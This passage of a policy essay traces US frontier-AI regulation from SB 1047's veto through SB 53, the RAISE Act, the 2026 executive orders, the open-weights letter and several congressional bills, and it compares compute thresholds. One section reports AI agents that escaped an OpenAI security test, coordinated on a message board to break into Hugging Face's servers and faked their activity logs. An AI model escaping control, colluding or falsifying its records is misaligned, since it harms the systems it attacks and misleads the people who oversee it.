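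Anthropic asked for amendments in July and cautiously supported the bill after getting many of them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Mowshowitz, who had criticised much of the Center for AI Policy's draft, called the amended SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

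### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to how it chose which models to regulate (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

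Hooker had made much the same criticism of compute thresholds that summer. The criticism is correct, but it is a reason to regulate more models, or different ones. That would have been worse for most open-source developers, because the $100 million test that Newsom disliked was their best protection in the bill.

He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk environment. This objection resembles Howard and Ng's argument for regulating applications and has the same weakness against a deliberate attacker. The bill's standards did apply to a large model whatever its purpose, but they concerned catastrophic harm and did not regulate each everyday use.

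Newsom did not mention open source, the shutdown duty or licensing in his message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and thought the state might have to act if Congress did not. Ng welcomed Newsom's demand for evidence-based rules as support for his own position, but Newsom took the danger much more seriously than Ng did.

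The governor asked Li and other researchers to help work out what should come next. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces that bill to the veto and the working group Newsom convened afterward.

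## Frontier laws without licences, and the licensing idea of 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's RAISE Act. Neither law requires a licence. Both cover only very large models and mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents. Critics who had objected to making developers ask permission, or to holding them responsible for what strangers do with published weights, should have found these laws much less objectionable than SB 1047.

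### What California and New York require

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, and models distilled from them |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
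| Permission to train or release | Not needed | Not needed |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. New York's bill was stricter at first. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Hochul agreed to sign only if the legislature amended the bill, and the amendments removed the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with California's.

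SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as a way of deploying it. A large developer must publish its safety framework and a report on the model, and can then publish the weights without anyone's approval. The framework must explain how the company protects its *unreleased* weights, so that duty ends when the company publishes them. The word "unreleased" settles a point that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 proposal had left open. Wiener also left out the shutdown duty and the yearly outside audit, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

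The revenue test protects small developers even if training becomes cheap. A university or a start-up with $50 million in sales that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from most of the duties. In California it would still have to publish a basic report with the model.

Other states have since added duties without requiring permission. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

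### Support and opposition

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the signed law a positive step. The role of Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the working group that Newsom convened after the veto, is better evidence of the academic critics' views. The group's June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 contains. Someone opposed to frontier rules as such would hardly have recommended these measures, although recommending them is not the same as endorsing a bill.

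Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, granted that SB 53 took some account of start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology, as Howard and Ng had objected to SB 1047. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were main funders of Leading the Future, a political fund. When Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the fund made him its first target. Neither state law as finally adopted contains a licence, a shutdown duty or new liability for other people's misuse, so the firm can't have been opposing such provisions in the laws themselves, though it may have feared that they would come later.

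### The OpenAI breach and the case for SB 1047

In the summer of 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that work towards a goal through many steps without supervision, escaped from an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

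The statute explains most of this. It covers incidents that kill or injure people, and cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach injured nobody, but the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law excuses deception only during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and a test of hacking skill is not clearly such an evaluation. The officials' reading of the law is defensible, but it isn't the only one they could have chosen. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

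In September Wiener said he believed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and that the people who had called his warnings science fiction were wrong. Bores called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, the new name of Encode Justice, said that under SB 1047 the state could have begun setting up compulsory audits. All three had already supported such laws.

Wiener has a fair case based on the text of SB 1047, which would have required a report when a model acted by itself in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The argument about audits is stronger. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the breach, but only because OpenAI allowed them to, and on its terms. They examined 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed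 not to judge how well its safeguards had worked. A company has much less power to set such limits when the law requires the audit. It's less clear that a yearly audit would have prevented the breach, since the auditor would mainly have checked whether OpenAI was following its own protocol.

A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have brought state policy forward by about two years. That is about right for audits, which would have begun in January 2026 under SB 1047 and will begin in Illinois in 2028.

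Few of SB 1047's political opponents said they had changed their minds. Eight Californian members of Congress had written to Newsom in August 2024, calling the dangers behind the bill hypothetical. Two years later, most of them declined to comment or did not reply, while Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the breach. That would intrude further into the laboratories than SB 1047 would have, so he isn't against rules for frontier AI. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now called for a stronger SB 53.

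The open-source critics of 2024 had mostly objected to holding a developer responsible for models it had published. The agents ran on a model whose weights OpenAI had kept private, so none of this addresses that objection.

### Utah's transparency bill

Utah's HB 286 is a clearer test than SB 1047 because it never contained anything like a licence. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google. The bill used the same two thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots that children might use, publish a child protection plan.

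On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

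The letter called the bill unfixable rather than asking for a specific change, such as a better shutdown clause, so it is good evidence that some opposition in 2026 extended to frontier rules that required only disclosure. It is weaker evidence about federal rules, because the administration also disliked the idea of each state writing its own. Three months later, one of the president's advisers was talking about approving models before release.

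### Hassett's comparison with drugs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Federal agencies then scrambled to get access too, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS traces the licensing idea of 2026 to the alarm over Mythos.

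Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business on 6 May that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, his comparison with the Food and Drug Administration describes a licence. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether testing would be compulsory, though Hassett thought it "really quite likely" that testing would extend to every AI company.

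Hassett was not the first to make the comparison. The Center for AI Safety had used it in its newsletter in 2023. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) credits Mike Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, and several others with proposing the same thing earlier. The article's writer works for Posner and might be inclined to notice his influence. Still, the officials who pressed for action in May were reacting to Mythos. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, names them as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and lists no safety group among them. Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's remark inside the administration, so she seems to have wanted some vetting without a licence.

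David Sacks led the opposition. A venture capitalist, he had been the president's AI adviser until March and still co-chaired his council on science and technology. He said on the same television network that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument for defending the targets in 2023, but Sacks drew a more sweeping conclusion from it.

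### A voluntary draft that still met resistance

The resulting draft order let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. A clause said that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of the heads of the large AI companies.

Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to the president between the previous evening and that morning, and he called off the ceremony. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a hostile name for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

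Not all of the industry agreed. OpenAI supported the 90-day draft, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly favoured working with the government, according to Semafor reporting summarised in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Other executives lobbied for a window of about two weeks. One possible motive, though nobody has shown it was the real one, is that Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that competed with OpenAI, and a review that delayed everyone might have hurt the companies that were behind more than the leader.

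The draft forbade the very thing that critics of licensing feared, yet the callers still opposed it. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, observes that even a framework with no penalties, designed in consultation with the industry, did not survive the industry's objections. Sacks told a senior official that he still worried the voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory. Ng had feared the same of President Biden's reporting rule. The phone calls are consistent with a dislike of all regulation, but also with a dislike of licensing and an expectation that every smaller rule will lead to it.

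### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies are to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

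Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes that clause to Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of Hassett's own council. It also says that Sacks won the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. All of this rests on one unnamed source. Just Security must be mistaken in describing the clause as new in the signed version, because Görgen had quoted it from the leaked draft in May.

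The word "publishing" matters to open developers because it covers releasing weights. They could also take part in the scheme easily, since the government gets access before the release and the developer has nothing to monitor or withdraw afterwards. The order has no compute threshold either. It selects models by testing one dangerous ability, as many critics of compute thresholds had asked, though developers would find the result of a classified test harder to predict than whether a model exceeds a set number of FLOP.

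Nobody outside the administration seems to have thought the scheme ambitious. CSIS doubted that it would change much, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Just Security thought a compulsory regime would be easiest to build for hacking, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, and regretted that the order did not create one. When the earlier draft seemed to have been abandoned, Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe, and Dean Ball, a much less worried former White House adviser, both thought its regime was probably worse than none. Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, found their view plausible.

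Section 3(c) is also narrower than it seems, because it specifies only what that section of the order does not authorise. It doesn't bind Congress or stop an agency from using powers it already has. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, American export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The signatories of the March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department had worried that officials might apply export controls to language models, and the June restrictions showed that the department could do so without a licensing law.

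### The open-model letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter defending open models. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own systems. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies, but they reject prohibition. They ask for more computing power for researchers and for shared data and evaluation tools, and they oppose "premature restrictions on open models".

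The letter names no bill, country or rival company, so readers have had to infer what prompted it. A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) adds that the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. It also mentions a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent any government ban or limit on open weights imposed in the name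 of safety.

The text suggests that the letter was mostly a response to concerns about China. It includes a whole paragraph defending distillation and arguing that lawmakers should not confuse it with theft, and American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. That paragraph would be irrelevant in a reply to the kill-switch bill, which two congressmen had introduced the day before. The letter was also not a response to the safety groups' 2023 licensing proposals, although the people who wrote it would presumably have disliked those too.

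The Turkish broadcaster NTV lists the first 25 signatories in *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and Hugging Face. EleutherAI joined later, and by 3 August there were more than 270 signatories. The letter opposes prohibition and premature restriction, not disclosure, so Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI could sign it and still support effective regulation of AI, as they said they did in 2024. It does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and we can't infer from their signatures what they thought of either state law.

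Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's business often predicts its position. Nvidia sells more chips if there are more models, while Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, did not sign. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, since their models were also mostly closed and both joined within days. OpenAI and Microsoft may still have supported compute thresholds, as they had earlier, because a company can favour both thresholds and open weights. But it had clearly become awkward for a large American technology company to be seen opposing open models.

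Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the familiar argument that nobody can revoke published weights. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Both sides found support in the Hugging Face breach. Axios called it a live test of Amodei's argument, but this was an overstatement because OpenAI could switch off the model concerned. The breach better supported the case for open weights. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models rejected its requests for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself. A closed provider could solve this by giving vetted security teams a less restricted service, but Hugging Face needed help immediately.

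### Proposals in Congress at the end of 2026

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought licensing back to Congress with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, temporarily halt some advanced models, and create a federal department to approve others. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute a covered model, and distribution would presumably include publishing its weights. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. The bill is stricter than the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which had no permanent ban.

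| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | By refusing authorisation, or under the outright ban | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | By halting the deployment of a dangerous model | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By ordering a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In committee |
| Senate negotiators' draft | By blocking an unsafe model | Draft in September |
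| Anthropic's draft | By asking a federal judge to suspend the model | Circulated in October |

Most of these let the government block a model, but developers don't need an official's approval before release, as they would under a licence. A release is legal until an official or a judge forbids it. This is much easier on developers with harmless models, but it works poorly for open weights unless a reporting rule warns the government before publication.

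Anthropic's draft has the highest bar, an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other official could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would include a duty of care. SB 1047's final text imposed such a duty, but SB 53 dropped it.

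The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is less of a threat to open developers than its name suggests because its coverage is limited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that its developer gives away may never earn that much, but a company that sold access to a popular open model could be covered. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the OpenAI breach that prompted it, which began in a test.

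The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation through which the leading AI companies would police themselves, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the plan had stalled.

Congress had passed none of these by the end of November. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

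A federal law could also undo what the states have done. The FRONTIER Act is sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, the main requirements of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, but had not yet published the text.

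## How the proposals compare

The thresholds proposed between 2023 and 2026 differ by a factor of about ten thousand. PauseAI's example threshold of one billion parameters comes to roughly 10²² FLOP, while Executive Order 14110 and the state laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP. The proposed duties range from filing a report to not training the model at all.

### Gladstone's example figures

Gladstone's action plan is the hardest of the large proposals to place on this scale. Its executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), asked Congress for a Frontier AI Systems Administration with licensing powers, almost the same name the Center for AI Policy gave the agency in its own bill. The plan starts from how much warning a government might want. Its "breakout timeline" is the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that is as good as the best in existence. The example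 regime aims for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4.

*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the plan's tiers, which start at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would have had to protect the weights of any model above 10²⁴, or of a somewhat smaller one that scored 70 per cent on MMLU. Under the plan, models above 10²⁵ counted as too dangerous to develop for the time being. GPT-4 was probably already above that level, since the research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes a milder example, in which the agency would set the limit just above the compute used to train GPT-4.

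Someone replying for Gladstone under Mowshowitz's post said all the numbers were illustrations of how to calculate a threshold, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. The plan's recommendation on open weights did not depend on the numbers. According to TIME, it was that the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

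### The proposals and laws

The bills pending in Congress are at the end of the table. Drafts that nobody had introduced by November 2026 are left out.

| Date | Author and proposal | Threshold | Main duty | Effect on open weights | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Center for AI Safety, comment to NTIA | 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% MMLU (examples) | Licence | Implied ban, if duties outlast release | Not adopted |
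| June 2023 | Hammond, comment to NTIA | Computation needed to match GPT-4 | Disclosure and audits | None directly | Not adopted |
| 2023 | Unsigned memo on licence requirements | About 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training | Licences for chips, training and release | Stricter release licence | Not adopted |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | 10²⁶ FLOP suggested; 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ for open models | Standards and disclosure, perhaps licences later | Possible delay or refusal | Research paper |
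| August 2023 | Center for AI Policy, launch proposal | 70% MMLU, a trillion tokens, 80 billion parameters or $10 million | Licence | Permission needed | Replaced by its authors |
| 2023 | The Future Society | 10²³ FLOP or 68% MMLU | Monitoring and withdrawal | Implied ban | Not adopted |
| 2023 | PauseAI | One billion parameters (example) | Approval to train | No separate rule | Campaign proposal |
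| 2023 | StopAI | 10²³ FLOP | No training | Ban on all models above it | Campaign proposal |
| Autumn 2023 | Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice | No number | Licence | Very hard to pass, if "deployment" includes release | Not adopted |
| October 2023 | President Biden, Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | Reporting | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| January 2024 | Center for AI Policy, planned bill | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% MMLU | No open release | Explicit ban | Replaced by its authors |
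| February 2024 | Harris and colleagues, Gladstone plan | 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP (examples) | Licence, then a ban on training | Urged officials to consider a ban | Not adopted |
| April 2024 | Center for AI Policy, model bill | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²⁶ or near-frontier ability | Registration; permits | Nearly impossible in the permit tier | Not enacted |
| June 2024 | European Union, AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction | Allowed, with the same duties as closed models | In force |
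| August 2024 | Wiener, SB 1047 as passed | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, safety protocol, audit | Allowed unless the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed September 2024 |
| April 2025 | Center for AI Policy, second bill | $1 billion spent on training | Deployment permit | Permission needed | Not enacted |
| September 2025 | Wiener, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties at $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents | Allowed | In force |
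| December 2025 | Bores, RAISE Act as amended | As SB 53, plus distilled models | As SB 53 | Allowed | Applies from January 2027 |
| June 2026 | President Trump's order | Secret test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access | None | In force |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan, FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Transparency, evaluation, reporting | Government could halt a dangerous model | Introduced |
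| July 2026 | Lieu and Moran, AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million training cost and $500 million earned | Slow or shut down after an incident | Few open models covered | In committee |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced models; permanent ban on superhuman ones | Authorisation | Permission needed to distribute | In committee |

### Open models measured against the thresholds

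The usual formula for training compute, six times parameters times training tokens, gives the totals below. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count in the formula. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token.

| Model | Calculation | FLOP | Highest line crossed | MMLU, % |
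|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²² | None | 45 |
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 55 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 69 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 70 |
| Phi-3-mini (2024) | 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) | 7.5 × 10²² | None | 69 |
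| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 87 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 88 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) | 2.98 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 88 |

The lines are 10²³, 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The MMLU scores come mostly from the developers, who did not all test the same way, so a difference of a point or two means little.

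None of these models used as many as 10²⁶ operations in training. The Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10²³ would have split the Llama 2 family. Meta could have published the 7B version without a licence but would have needed one for the 13B version, which answers little more than half the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice exam. The Center probably did not intend this result.

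A benchmark test can catch a model that the compute test misses. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which can run on a phone, is below 10²³ FLOP, but its MMLU score puts it in the class of models that The Future Society wanted regulators to monitor continuously and be able to withdraw. Kimi K2 is less than 1 per cent below the Center for AI Policy's January 2024 compute threshold, a much smaller gap than the error in the formula for estimating compute. Its MMLU score of 88 would have made open release illegal anyway. The Center's launch proposal would also have covered Llama 2 7B, because Meta trained it on more than a trillion tokens.

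A parameter test is likely to misclassify mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. Training it on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the Center for AI Safety's compute threshold, but the model exceeds the 80-billion-parameter threshold. The drafters in 2023 mostly had older designs in mind, which use every parameter for every token.

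### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep buying more computation, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold each year, whether or not they are dangerous. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted more than thirty by June 2025. In early 2024, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post calculated that Meta could train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP by running half of its planned 350,000 chips for a year.

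Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Take an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. Three years is 36 months, so by October 2026 the same ability would need:

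- 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the central estimate;
- 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/5) ≈ 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP if the halving time is 5 months;
- 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/14) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it is 14 months.

The central figure is slightly less compute than Alibaba used to train Qwen3 235B, and would cost about $3 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. The fast end of the range is below the compute used for Llama 2 70B, while the slow end is above the European threshold. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, a regulator would therefore have to choose a figure within a 25-fold range.

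The real uncertainty is larger, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which isn't the same as an ability to do harm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the gain appears only in large models, so progress for small ones has been far slower. But the table suggests faster progress. Kimi K2 matched Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU a year later with about a thirteenth of the computation, while a halving time of 8 months predicts a little over a third. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because both models score near the top of the exam's range and developers can train for such exams.

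Because of these two trends, a regulator has to raise the threshold to spare harmless models but lower it to keep covering a dangerous ability. If an agency had lowered the 10²⁶ threshold in line with the central estimate, the threshold in October 2026 would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B. A licensing requirement that started well above every open model would then have applied to models that were already public, without any change in policy.

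One commenter replying to Mowshowitz thought that regulators would probably never lower a threshold, so they must set it low at the start, perhaps low enough to cover GPT-4, even though people would find that ridiculous. This is the best argument for the low thresholds proposed in 2023, but following it would mean years of licensing for models that couldn't do much harm. Another commenter added that a legal limit on FLOP would itself push researchers to use fewer.

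Pistillo and colleagues want every compute threshold to come with a procedure for updating it, and the Institute for Law & AI made a similar point in its comments to Newsom's working group. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains the benchmark clause in that bill's early text as another way to keep the threshold current as algorithms improve.

Trump's June 2026 order avoids the problem by testing hacking ability directly. But as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out, it gives no public definition of a covered model, so outsiders can't make a table like the one above for it.

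Gladstone made the most drastic proposal. According to TIME, Gladstone suggested that the agency could explore blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but acknowledged that this might harm American industry and be unworkable.

### Licensing and reporting

People arguing about "compute thresholds" were often talking about different rules. Three of them need separating:

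- Licensing at the level of models already released would have applied to new models no better than ones people were running. The proposals of this kind came from the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, and from the Center for AI Policy in August 2023. The Future Society's duties, StopAI's ban and the Center for AI Policy's January 2024 ban on open release belong here by their effect, though none is strictly a licence. So does the Gladstone plan if one uses its example figures.
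- Licensing above a high threshold would have left those models alone, at least at first. Anderljung and colleagues' possible future licences are of this kind, as are the unsigned memo's training licence and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill. Its April 2024 bill fits if one goes by the compute figure, although the clause on near-frontier ability could have pulled in an open model far below 10²⁶.
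- Reporting only is the approach of Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Hammond's proposal comes close, with outside audits added.

Sanders and Casar's bill proposes licensing but gives no compute figure, so it is hard to say how many released models it would cover. The Future of Life Institute's letter doesn't give a compute figure either.

A few measures fit none of the three categories. SB 1047 would have required much more than a report, but not a licence. The EU's AI Act requires testing and risk reduction without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model that had not needed their approval.

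Changing the compute threshold alone can move a proposal from one group to another. Mowshowitz liked Gladstone's structure but wanted the tier with protected weights to start at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, and no outright ban below 10²⁷. Falcon 180B and Llama 3.1 405B would both have stayed legal to publish under his thresholds, even with the same agency and permits.

Public debate often blurred these distinctions. Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*, a newsletter essay from the week Meta released the model, listed the Center for AI Safety's de facto ban, Gladstone's proposed felony and the EU's systemic-risk class together. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded all three thresholds, and its release without any evident catastrophe is fair evidence against treating models of that size as too dangerous to publish. It is much weaker evidence against the European rules, which let Meta publish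 the model subject to certain duties. One reader replied that most of the safety people he followed had never claimed that GPT-4-class models posed catastrophic risks.

Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models* also blurs the classes of proposal. It describes the order as grouping open models with those "needing pre-release testing" above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the order required reports of tests already done, not testing itself. The Center for AI Safety's reassurance to open-source developers blurred the classes too.

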